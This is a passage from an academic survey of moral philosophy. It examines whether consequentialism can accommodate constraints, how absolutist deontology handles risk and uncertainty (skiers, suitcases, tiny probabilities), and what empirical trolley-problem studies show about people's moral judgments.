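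To exclude such rankings, Nair adds one modest assumption, which he calls *Unanimity*: if everybody ought to prefer one outcome to another, it is better. He then imagines that A and B, in separate rooms, have each hired three assassins to kill three innocent people. Each can push a button, and a computer then calls off some of the assassins, leaving these numbers of murders:

| | B doesn't push | B pushes |
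|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't push** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 0 |
| **A pushes** | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, if A pushes, A commits one murder fewer and B commits two more. If A may not commit one murder to prevent two, he ought to push, and by the same reasoning so should B. A shared ranking can give these verdicts only if each push improves the outcome. It must therefore rank the outcome where both push, with four murders, as best, and the outcome where neither pushes, with two, as worst. But A and B each commit fewer murders if neither pushes, and fewer people die, so both ought to prefer that outcome. By Unanimity it is better than the outcome where both push, which contradicts the ranking.

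Nair accepts Brown's argument that a shared ranking can't accommodate constraints, an argument that needs no assumption about what is good. But Mary and Sally's two worlds may be equally good, so Brown's case doesn't show that a constraint ever forbids the act with the best outcome. The case of the assassins does show this, given Unanimity, because in at least one of the choices the forbidden act must have the better outcome. Someone who agrees with Setiya could still reply that A and B ought to prefer the four murders to the two, because the two would be committed in breach of a constraint. That reply is consistent, but it plainly involves preferring more deaths.

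### Muñoz's objection

Even if the restated theory gives all the right verdicts, it may have lost what made consequentialism attractive. Muñoz argues that the claim that producing the best outcome is never wrong can seem obvious only if we think acting consists entirely in producing outcomes. A belief can be unjustified even when holding it would have the best results. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the money is no evidence that it does. Acts may also have reasons that don't come from results, such as a promise you made or someone's rights. If they do, it is no surprise that an act with the best outcome can be wrong.

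Muñoz then argues that consequentializers have to give up this picture of action. He imagines a villain who can make people vanish by willing it. In one case, five people will vanish unless he makes a sixth vanish, so he kills one to save five. In another, all six will vanish, and he can save either the five or the one, so he saves the five and lets the one die. Both cases end with five people alive and one gone, but a consequentializer who wants to forbid the killing must rank it as worse than letting the one die.

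The consequentializer can say that the outcome does differ, because it includes a killing. Muñoz replies that this presupposes a difference between killing and letting die instead of supplying one. The difference lies in the situation the villain was responding to, since the sixth person was in no danger until he acted. But if the situation can bear directly on what we may do, so can a right or a promise, and the consequentializer has no reason left to insist that these matter only through the outcome.

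The best reply for consequentializers is probably Portmore's account of action, which Muñoz quotes. Every intentional act aims at making the world go a certain way, and even a runner who aims only at running aims at a world in which she runs. It is then natural to think that our reasons for acting come from our reasons for preferring some ways the world might go to others. On this account it would be strange to forbid someone to bring about exactly what she ought to prefer, even if what she brings about includes the act itself as well as its later effects.

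This keeps something attractive, but little that is distinctively consequentialist. A non-consequentialist can agree that the surgeon ought to prefer the outcome in which he leaves the young man alone. Benjamin Sachs made this point against the whole project, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Whatever ranking the consequentializer constructs, her opponent can adopt it and agree that it is always permissible to bring about what one ought to prefer. They then disagree only about whether the wrongness of an act or the preference against it comes first. Consequentializers hold that operating is wrong because of what the surgeon ought to prefer. Their opponents hold that he ought to prefer not to operate because the young man has refused and the operation would kill him. The second explanation seems better. Similarly, a neighbour who hopes a father will sit with his sick daughter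 does so because she is his daughter.

### What is verbal and what is not

Dreier thinks that a theory and its restated version differ only in notation, like the same temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. He is right that the label "consequentialist" settles very little. One could just as easily make utilitarianism Kantian by adding to Kant's principle the assumption that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. Calling a broken promise a bad feature of an outcome rather than a wrong act can also be just a difference in wording.

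However, the comparison with temperature fails when we ask for reasons. If God doesn't exist, someone who thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it loses his reason for thinking so, but someone who merely ranks outcomes by whether the agent keeps the Ten Commandments does not. Since only the first view depends on God's existence, the two are not the same theory in different notation.

Whether everyone shares one ranking of outcomes is also a substantive question. Dreier himself holds in *Structures of normative theories* (1993) that the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories deserves more attention than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. The contrast can change the verdict on a case. A shared ranking can count a killing as bad in itself, apart from the death, but the judge must then weigh his one killing against the mob's five. On a ranking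 relative to the judge, his own killing can count against framing the man however many killings the framing would prevent. Whatever she calls her theory, a consequentializer who forbids the framing on this ground is judging the means in itself and agrees with the non-consequentialist about the innocent man.

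## Acting under uncertainty about who is harmed and whether a constraint applies

The judge in Judge and Rioters knows that the man he could frame is innocent, and the surgeon in Transplant knows whom he would kill. Philosophers usually state constraints for cases like these, as prohibitions on doing a known kind of thing to a known person. But a jury can never be completely sure that the man it convicts is guilty, and a rescuer may know that her plan will kill somebody without knowing who. Consequentialists can handle both kinds of uncertainty with expected value. Non-consequentialists have to decide whether a constraint against killing the innocent applies to someone who is probably guilty, and whether it forbids an act that will kill one person but improves everyone's chances of survival.

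### How sure must one be?

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what absolutists should do when they don't know whether someone is guilty. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. You don't know whether he is doing it on purpose or has no idea of the danger. If he intends it, you may shoot. If he doesn't know, he is innocent, and an absolute ban on killing the innocent forbids shooting him, whatever the consequences.

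An absolutist who forbids the shot whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent will end up forbidding nearly everything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any act might break a forgotten promise, so an absolute rule against risking a broken promise would forbid almost every act. If the ban applies only when the skier is certainly innocent, it will hardly ever apply, because people are rarely certain. So the absolutist seems to need a threshold *t*, a probability of innocence above which killing is forbidden whatever is at stake.

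Suppose *t* is 5 per cent. Two skiers are coming down separate slopes, each about to kill ten different people, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either of them. But the probability that at least one is innocent is:

**1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784**

The chance that at least one skier is innocent is nearly 8 per cent, which is above the threshold, so you may not shoot both, even though the two shots are unrelated. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises when each skier's chance of innocence is just below the new one.

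Huemer shows that the problem affects any theory on which no amount of one thing can outweigh another, including some consequentialist ones. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor who agrees with Parfit has $20,000, and two artists need $10,000 each. If each artist has a chance just below *t* of producing a masterpiece, each gift is a mistake on its own, because the money would do more good for the poor. Yet funding both is right, because the chance of at least one masterpiece is above *t*.

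An absolutist might answer that the shots aren't independent. Once you have shot one skier, you have used up most of the risk you are allowed and must spare the other. This rule works badly for courts. Even if a court convicts people only when their chance of being innocent is a thousandth of *t*, or one in 20,000, the chance that at least one conviction was a mistake passes 5 per cent after about a thousand convictions, and the court would have to stop punishing anyone. Giving each jury its own allowance works no better. In Huemer's example, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence must be 99 per cent sure to convict again, while a new jury needs to be only 95 per cent sure.

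Aboodi, Borer and Enoch give a better reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*. They argue that constraints protect individual people, and a pair of skiers is not a further person with rights of its own. If neither skier has a good enough complaint about being shot, nobody has one about the two shots together. This seems right about the skiers, and it avoids the conclusion that the courts must close.

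Huemer tests a version of this reply that limits the risk to each individual to 10 per cent. A soldier in a just war can end it by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million non-combatants. Each inhabitant runs only a 10 per cent risk, so the rule forbids the shooting and may allow the missile. A defender can avoid this by asking instead how likely the people she kills are to be innocent, which is 100 per cent for whichever city the missile hits. But Huemer also gives the soldier the option of bombing a building that holds 500 people, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are non-combatants and a 90 per cent chance that all are combatants. Under the revised rule, the bombing is still preferable to shooting the brother,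 which is very hard to accept.

Anscombe limited her absolute prohibition to intended killing, but this does not remove the uncertainty, even if people know their own intentions. Whoever shoots the skier certainly intends to kill him, and the doubt is about whether he is innocent. If the ban covers only those who aim at killing *innocent* people as such, a pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrender can escape it by saying that he would have been just as pleased if everyone there had been a soldier. To condemn him, the ban must cover killing people whom one has good reason to think innocent, and Huemer asks how good the reason has to be.

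Some absolutists have tried to explain where a probability threshold could come from. In an example from Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, a man has tickets for a game this afternoon but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house. Assume that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and that breaking one is worse than any boredom. If the chance that he promised is one half, painting is equally likely to result in a kept promise or a dull afternoon, and the game is equally likely to result in an enjoyable afternoon or a broken promise. Painting's good result is better than the game's, and its bad result is less bad, so he has no reason to choose the game. If the chance is below one half, the argument fails, because the game is then more likely to be enjoyable than painting is to keep a promise.

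This threshold is principled, but the argument rules out only acts above it. An absolutist also wants to forbid punishing a man who is 45 per cent likely to be innocent, and she needs another principle to do so.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, thinks that risk changes which act a person is doing, and that it is a mistake to treat a risky act as a fraction of a killing. Driving a truck across farmland where children play, when the cab is too high for the driver to see them, has its own moral rules, whether or not he hits anyone. He may not do it even to bring food to a famine, but he should do it in the harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away. This view is close to how we ordinarily talk about recklessness, but it does not settle where the boundary lies between a reckless drive and an acceptable one.

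Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that theories cannot avoid the problem if they forbid an act because of its risk, whatever the alternatives. Theories that compare the available acts can avoid it, for example by forbidding any act that is more wrongful than some alternative. But this rule would presumably forbid shooting a skier who is almost certainly a murderer to save ten people, unless it also counts letting the ten die as a wrong.

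Huemer's own solution is to give up absolutism. If killing an innocent person has a finite weight *W*, an action with a probability *p* of doing so has the weight *p* × *W*. If *W* is 100 lives, a 4 per cent chance that a skier is innocent counts as four lives, so you may shoot one skier to save ten people, and both to save twenty. A threshold deontologist can accept this, but a high threshold will make her very cautious. If *W* is 1,000 lives, the same 4 per cent chance counts as forty lives, and she must let each skier kill ten people.

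### People in suitcases

A different problem arises when an agent knows that she will kill an innocent person but not which one. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) illustrates this with a version of Footbridge. A, B and C are in separate suitcases, two on the track in front of a runaway trolley and one on a bridge above it. Someone has just shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Pushing a lever will topple the suitcase on the bridge, stopping the trolley but killing the person inside.

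If you do nothing, each of them has a 2/3 chance of dying, and if you push the lever, each has a 1/3 chance. Pushing is therefore in everyone's interest, as far as anyone can tell. Nozick objected to sacrificing a person who gets nothing in return, but here each person's chance of living doubles. If all three could tell you they agreed, even the means principle would allow the push, because it concerns using people without their consent. It is harder to decide whether to push when you can't ask them.

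Many deontologists want to allow the push when nobody knows who is on the bridge and forbid it when everybody does. Johann Frick has defended a form of Scanlon's contractualism that also judges acts by each person's prospects. Rüger (2018) challenges it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. Kowalczyk objects that such views go wrong when the agent learns more along the way.

Suppose the lever is rusty. You must start pushing at 12:00 and keep going until the trolley arrives at 13:15, but at 13:00 everyone will look out of their suitcases. If you stop then, the person on the bridge will be mildly traumatized by how close he came to death. At 12:00 pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At 13:00 you see that A, say, is on the bridge. Pushing is no longer in A's interest, so you have to stop. The other two die, as they would have if you had never started, and A has been traumatized with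 no benefit to anyone.

You might look ahead and not start, since you know that you will stop. Kowalczyk then changes the case so that the lever works at once and you can use it at either 12:00 or 13:00. Using it at 12:00 will mildly traumatize the two survivors, who will have to listen to an extra hour of screaming. But you know that you won't use it at 13:00, because by then you will have seen who is on the bridge. Waiting therefore leaves everyone with a 2/3 chance of death, so you should use it at 12:00. Yet using it at 13:00 would also have killed only one person and would have spared the survivors the trauma, so you are making people worse off to avoid finding out whom you are killing.

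This is easier to defend than Kowalczyk allows. Anyone who pushes at 13:00 kills a person who can see that he is on the bridge and may be begging her to stop, whereas someone who pushes at 12:00 does not. Perhaps avoiding that is worth the trauma. Giving ignorance so much weight is much harder to defend in other cases. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog essay on Kowalczyk's paper, imagines a woman who could push someone off an ordinary footbridge to save five others. She knows the names of all six people but not who is standing where, and they are blind, so they don't know either. If she runs up with her eyes shut and pushes, she improves everyone's chance of survival, but closing her eyes surely doesn't make the killing right.

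Another way out is to stick to a plan that was once in everyone's interest. Thomson held in 1990 that one may kill a person to save others if it was earlier to the whole group's advantage that someone in it should die, and the only change is that we now know who. On this view, you can wait until 13:00 and then push. But then whether you may kill someone today depends on the past. Suppose you foresaw thirty years ago that A, B and C would be in this position, and you can now see who is on the bridge. The view implies that whether you may push depends on whether you also foresaw who it would be, which Kowalczyk finds hard to believe.

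Caspar Hare and Setiya each defend an intermediate view. Hare thinks you must push when nobody knows who is on the bridge, and may either push or not when everybody knows. Setiya thinks you may either push or not when nobody knows, partly because people have a right to be free of unwanted intervention, and must not push when everybody knows. Kowalczyk replies to Setiya that the case would be no different if the suitcases held children too young to have any autonomy. Hare's and Setiya's views also both permit someone to start pushing the rusty lever and then stop.

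Deontologists who forbid the push even when nobody knows who is on the bridge avoid these difficulties, but they have to explain why it is wrong to do what is best for everyone. Kowalczyk makes this harder to explain by splitting the push into steps, using an example of Hare's. A second track runs beside the first, with its own trolley, its own bridge and three suitcases full of sand. Buttons *a*, *b* and *c* move A, B and C, respectively, to the matching places on the second track. Pressing any button also topples whatever is on the second bridge, which stops the second trolley.

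Pressing *a* cuts A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and doesn't affect B or C. Likewise, each of the other buttons helps one person and affects no one else. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever. Each press therefore looks right, though the three together are supposed to be wrong. This is the reverse of Huemer's prison case, where each turn of a dial looked wrong but the two together looked right.

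One could say that whether to press *a* depends on whether you will go on to press the others. Kowalczyk therefore replaces the buttons with a timer, which you can stop at any of these times:

| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | nobody, and the survivor is mildly traumatized |
| 12:30 | A, B and C |
| 13:00 | A and B |
| 13:30 | A |
| never | nobody |

At 13:30 you should stop, because stopping helps A and affects nobody else. If you know that, you should stop at 13:00 for B's sake, and by the same reasoning at 12:30 for C's. So at 12:00 you know that if you let the timer run, you will move all three, which amounts to pushing the lever. If that is wrong, you must stop the timer at 12:00. Two people then die and the third is traumatized, although the same two would have died without the trauma if you had let the timer run out.

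The deontologist can refuse to stop the timer at 12:30, but that leaves C with twice the risk of death without benefiting anyone else. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, offers her a possible reason to refuse. If only A moves, no one can die for another person's benefit. The chance that someone does is 2/3 if A and B move, and it becomes certain if all three move. Kowalczyk calls it "causal fetishism" to care more about whether this happens than about the people affected, and he has a good case. If C turns out to be on the bridge, his body only does what the sand would have done, so moving him is a gamble purely for his own sake.

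The blog essay tests the same deontologist's view with a medical case. Ten patients are in a coma, and nine have a fatal disease. A drug will cure the nine and kill the healthy one, and the doctor can't tell who is healthy. It seems she should treat them all. A deontologist who forbids pushing the lever can't justify this by saying that treatment is in everyone's interest, since he doesn't think that is enough. But he can say that the healthy patient's death is a side effect, while the person on the bridge dies as a means, so this case damages his view less than the timer case does.

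Kowalczyk also uses such cases to defend Harsanyi's appeal to choices made in ignorance. Someone like the young man in Transplant may ask why such a choice should bind him now, and Kowalczyk answers that the ignorance is sometimes real. Suppose a coin will decide which of two people could be harmed to give the other a larger benefit. Before the toss, a plan to inflict the harm however the coin lands is in both people's interest. He argues that if it is right to adopt the plan, it is right to carry it out, and that inflicting the harm should then be right even if there was never a coin. A deontologist can reject the step from adopting the plan to carrying it out. It may be in someone's interest to sign up for a dangerous experiment, but most people think he can still withdraw on the day.

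### A tiny chance of an enormous benefit

Expected value deals easily with many ordinary risks. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Frank Jackson's example of a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it. Of two others, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should give the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

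The same rule gives a disturbing answer when the probability is tiny and the stakes are vast. Suppose that killing the young man in Transplant would no longer save the five patients, but would have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a plague that will otherwise kill all eight billion people on Earth. If we count only lives, the expected gain is eight lives minus his, or seven, compared with a net gain of four in the original case. So an act consequentialist who goes by expected value has a stronger reason to kill him than before, although his death will almost certainly save no one.

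The consequentialist can reply that nobody has evidence good enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. That is a strong practical reason to leave the young man alone, but the critic can stipulate that the estimate is sound, as McCloskey did in his sheriff example.

Another reply is to ignore chances below some tiny level. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that this would also help absolutists, who could then disregard very small chances of violating a duty. But the cut-off brings back the problem of the two skiers. Suppose we ignore chances below one in a million, and the manager of a chemical plant skips a safety check every day, with a one in two million chance of disaster each time. The cut-off lets him ignore the risk on any given day, but over thirty years it adds up to about half a per cent.

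A consequentialist could also cap value, so that extra lives count for less and less once a great many are at stake. If saving eight billion people were worth only a hundred million times as much as saving one, a one in a billion chance of saving them would be worth a tenth of a life, and the killing would be wrong. But some people's lives would then add almost nothing to the total, which is hard to reconcile with the equal concern for everyone that Sidgwick and Smart relied on.

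Someone who accepts a constraint against killing can refuse, but a threshold deontologist has to say whether expected lives count towards her threshold. If they do, and the threshold is 1,000 lives, the expected lives saved by stopping the plague fall well short. They would pass the threshold if 125 times as many lives depended on stopping the plague, as they might if we included future generations. She can avoid this by adopting Nagel's demand for extreme certainty, but then she has to say how certain she must be.

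## How much people's verdicts on the cases prove

Most arguments against act consequentialism have the same form. The theory implies that the surgeon should operate, the surgeon should not operate, and so the theory is false. A consequentialist who accepts the implication has to deny that the surgeon should refuse, as Smart did in effect when he accepted the unwelcome verdict on McCloskey's sheriff. Whether this denial is reasonable depends on how strong our verdicts are as evidence. They are weak evidence if few people share them, if they change with the order in which people hear the cases, or if their causes have nothing to do with right and wrong.

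### Philosophers and everyone else

An online survey in late 2020 was completed by 1,785 academic philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited. Asked about a trolley that a switch can turn from five people towards one, 63 per cent said that one ought to switch and 13 per cent that one ought not to. On Footbridge, 22 per cent said that one ought to push and 56 per cent that one ought not to. The rest gave some other answer, perhaps because the questions asked what one *ought* to do, so philosophers who think that turning the trolley is permissible but not required had no obvious reply.

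In the same survey, 532 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, but only 382 said to push, so at least 150 consequentialists did not. They may have doubted that pushing would have the best outcome in anything like real life, or they may have been unable to believe what their theory implied. Among people who had answered a similar survey in 2009, the largest shift on any question was about six points, towards leaving the trolley alone. This may be partly because Thomson had published her change of mind about the passer-by in 2008.

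The largest study of the general public is Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). They collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Each visitor saw Switch (their name for Bystander at the Switch), Loop and Footbridge in random order, and chose what a man in blue should do.

| Who answered | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
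|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 63% | not asked | 22% |
| Public, average of 42 countries | 81% | 72% | 51% |

In all 42 countries, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge, which is impressive agreement about the order. But about half of these people would push the man, whereas everyone Thomson asked said you may not. The sample partly explains the difference, since people chose to take part and about a third were young, college-educated men. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge has risen for decades, to between 45 and 60 per cent among people born after 1990.

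How readily people accept a sacrifice also varies from place to place. Americans accepted it much more often than Chinese or Japanese participants. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to give the answer that saves more lives. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such answers among a farming people in Nicaragua.

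Awad and colleagues found that acceptance of the sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. They suggest that people tend to distrust anyone who approves of sacrificing someone, and that a bad reputation does more harm where relationships are hard to replace. A correlation between countries can't prove this, but if they are right, some people condemn the sacrifice partly because approving of it would make them look bad.

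### What makes pushing seem worse

The averages for Loop and Footbridge, the two versions that need the man's body, are 21 points apart, while those for Switch and Loop are only nine points apart. So the means principle can't explain most of the gap between Switch and Footbridge, because it treats Loop and Footbridge alike unless one accepts Kamm's argument that the passer-by in Loop doesn't intend the collision. Another difficulty for the principle is that 72 per cent accept turning the trolley in Loop.

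Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared stories that differed in one respect at a time. People judged harm more severely when the agent caused it by acting rather than by failing to act, when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when the agent touched the victim. In explaining their answers, participants often cited action or contact but seldom cited the difference between means and side effects. These results are compatible both with the view that the doctrine of double effect puts into words something people already grasp and with the view that it gives a name to a bias.

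Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, replaced contact with *personal force*, meaning force on the victim that comes from the agent's own muscles. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without contact, and dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever involves neither. They found that people judged a sacrifice less acceptable when it involved personal force, but only if the agent intended the harm as a means. Someone who knocks a man off a narrow bridge while running to reach a switch uses personal force, but the man's fall is a side effect.

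Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. The researchers excluded more than 80 per cent of them from the main analysis, mostly because they already knew such dilemmas or had failed an attention check. On a scale from 1 to 9, personal force lowered the acceptability of the trolley sacrifice by about 0.6 points in Western countries, 0.9 in Eastern ones and 1.1 in Southern ones. A second pair of stories, about a speedboat and people drowning, gave similar results.

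The evidence that personal force matters more when the harm is a means was weaker outside the West. The researchers measured its strength with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the hypothesis that an effect exists with how well they fit the hypothesis that it doesn't. They counted a value above 10 as strong evidence. The Bayes factor was about 150 billion in the Western countries, 9.4 in the Southern ones and 0.6 in the Eastern ones. When the researchers included people who knew the dilemmas, it rose to about three million in the South but only 2.9 in the East.

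Lynds and Mackinnon (2024) ran a smaller replication, *Effects of personal force and physical contact on moral decision-making*, with 268 participants. Personal force again made people judge the sacrifice more harshly, though FORRT's catalogue of replications classes the overall outcome as mixed in its entry *Pushing moral buttons*.

Personal force can't fully explain people's verdicts either. The philosopher Peter Railton invented a case in which you could beckon to a large man who can't see the trolley, so that he steps in front of it and stops it with his body. Nobody touches him, yet most people in Railton's study rejected the act. In another of his cases, you shove a man into a suicide bomber who is about to board a crowded bus, and people accepted this about as readily as turning a trolley. Railton also asked people how they would feel about a roommate who had done one of these things,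 and 79 per cent said they would have less trust in the one who beckoned.

McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, showed that a flaw in Railton's materials had probably affected his results. They ran a stricter version with larger samples and found that people's judgments were influenced both by personal force and by whether the harm was a means or a side effect. They also cite a meta-analysis that found the means distinction had a small effect. So people do judge it worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, but Footbridge makes the effect look larger than it is.

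Railton's question about the roommate supports Smart's suggestion that our horror at the sheriff may be a response more to his character than to his act. If people who condemn the push are partly saying whom they would trust, their answers are weaker evidence that the push is wrong.

### The order of the stories

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers, other academics and members of the public the same cases in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. In a 2015 follow-up, philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion, were no less affected. Making people reflect before answering didn't reduce the effect.

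These results are a problem for anyone who appeals to the considered judgments of experts. If a philosopher's acceptance of double effect depends partly on which story she read first, the doctrine's fit with her verdicts on those same stories does little to confirm it.

But the effect is lopsided. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argued in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* that people's verdicts shift on acts they normally accept, when those acts come after one they normally condemn. Someone who has just refused to push a man becomes less willing to turn the trolley, but turning the trolley first doesn't make people much more willing to push. The verdict that turning is permissible is therefore less stable than the verdict that pushing is wrong, which fits Thomson's later view better than it fits consequentialism.

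### When the harm is real

All the answers so far are about imaginary deaths. Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought Belgian students into a room with two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful electric shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but only a dozen students were certain of that beforehand.

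Of the 192 students who faced the choice with real mice, 16 per cent let the five mice take the shock. Among 83 others who only imagined the situation, 34 per cent said they would. The students had also judged ten trolley-style dilemmas. Their answers predicted what students said they would do in the imagined situation, but not what students did with real mice. Those who favoured sacrifice in the dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort about their real choice.

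Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, replied that their earlier experiments had found the opposite. Five children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, which would make one other child lose a meal instead. With real meals at stake, 80 per cent of British participants clicked, compared with 91 per cent who predicted they would. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 49 and 73 per cent.

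Colman and his colleagues also tested a Footbridge version, in which participants had to drag the single child's photograph into the path of the threat. Fewer people judged this permissible than judged the switch permissible, but the number who dragged the photograph did not differ significantly from the number who used the switch. They rightly warn that this doesn't prove the numbers were the same.

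Bostyn's group has since run two studies with human volunteers, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. The 794 participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and giving a shock to a third person instead. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well, better than in the mouse experiment. How close the participants stood to the person they might harm made no significant difference.

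Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Bostyn writes in an essay on the work, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, that the first choice did not help predict the second. Both can be true if roughly 80 per cent of people shocked the single person in each round, because two unrelated choices would then differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent, of cases. Some participants said that the two people at least had each other, and others said they didn't want to decide who suffered.

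In the most recent experiment, reported in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) told 301 people that a trolley would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses unless they diverted it onto a track with a different number of bonuses. These 301 people had all answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier, and those answers helped to predict their choices with real bonuses. But the stakes were tiny, and most people chose whatever destroyed the least money.

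What people say about imaginary cases is loosely connected to what they do. This matters more for psychology than for the dispute about ends and means, because philosophers appeal to what people judge, not to how they behave under pressure. A student who sends the shock to the single mouse may think he is doing wrong. The second round of shocks is more relevant to the dispute. Consequentialists who count only the amount of pain should have no reason to change their choice, and neither should people who refuse to harm anyone. Many participants apparently followed neither theory.

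### Greene's two processes

The American psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues (2001) published the study that started most of this work, *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. They scanned the brains of nine people in each of two experiments while the participants judged sixty dilemmas. Greene called a dilemma *personal* if, roughly, the agent himself would seriously harm a particular person, as in Footbridge. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that other research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than people who rejected it, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

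Greene developed a *dual-process* account from this. On this account, an automatic emotional response makes us judge that we shouldn't push the man, while slower, more deliberate reasoning leads us to compare the number of lives. He likens the two to a camera's automatic settings and its manual mode. In Switch the emotional response is weak, so people usually judge by the number of lives.

Some of the evidence for this has not held up. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the response times and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the act, such as a teenager killing her unwanted baby. A consequentialist would reject that too, so a fast "no" doesn't show that emotion favours constraints. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports experiments on 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, some of whom had to answer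 under time pressure or while doing a distracting task. If deliberation produces the answers that save more lives, the time pressure and distraction should have made those answers rarer, but they had no effect.

Bostyn and his colleagues thought their mouse experiment also counted against the account, because a real dilemma should stir more emotion and so lead more people to refuse, but fewer refused. McHugh and colleagues add that people sometimes reject a sacrifice after deliberating and sometimes accept one because of what they feel. Dickinson did find that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking more often minimised the loss when the money was real. But they did so less often in hypothetical choices, so this is weak support for the account. We can be fairly confident that emotion contributes to the verdict on Footbridge, but much less confident that the verdict that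 saves more lives comes from a separate and more rational process.

### The argument from irrelevant features

Greene thinks that findings like these should change our moral views. In a later comment on his trolley research, Greene calls the project a search for "double-wide reflective equilibrium". Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together, and Greene wants to include what science tells us about where the judgments come from. Applied to Footbridge, the argument runs as follows:

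1. People's verdict against pushing the man depends partly on whether the agent uses personal force.
2. Whether the agent uses personal force makes no moral difference.
3. So the verdict depends partly on something that makes no moral difference, and we should give it less weight.

The philosopher Peter Singer (2005) argued along similar lines in *Ethics and Intuitions*. Our ancestors lived in small groups where people could hurt each other only at close range, with hands, sticks or stones. They could therefore have evolved an emotional response to shoving someone to his death, but not to killing him by throwing a switch. Singer thought it obviously made no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago or only in the last two centuries. He concluded that we should choose the better outcome rather than trust this response.

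Selim Berker (2009) replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the second premise is a moral claim, which no brain scan supports. We reach it by thinking about cases, just as non-consequentialists reach their own principles. Once we have it, the scans add nothing, because it doesn't matter which part of the brain responds to an irrelevant feature. The evolutionary story doesn't favour either side. Our concern for other people's welfare presumably has an evolutionary history too, so if such a history discredits a judgment, it also discredits the consequentialist's starting point.

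Greene replies that scientific findings can support moral conclusions when combined with a moral premise that nobody disputes. If a study shows that juries are harsher to black defendants, everyone will agree that something is wrong with their verdicts, though the study contains no moral claim. This is a good reply as far as it goes. Berker seems right that the brain scans are irrelevant, but experiments on judgment are relevant, since Cushman and his colleagues found that people often can't say what their verdicts depend on. We need experiments to establish the first premise, that people's verdicts depend on whether the killer uses his muscles. Hardly any non-consequentialist would deny the second, that this makes no moral difference. Kant, Quinn and Kamm never claimed that it does.

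However, this conclusion is weaker than Singer needs. Personal force explains only some of the opposition to pushing, and by Greene's own account it matters only when the harm is a means. A non-consequentialist can therefore discount the opposition that comes from personal force and keep the rest. To dismiss the rest, the consequentialist would also have to show that the difference between a means and a side effect is irrelevant, which philosophers were already disputing before the brain-imaging research.

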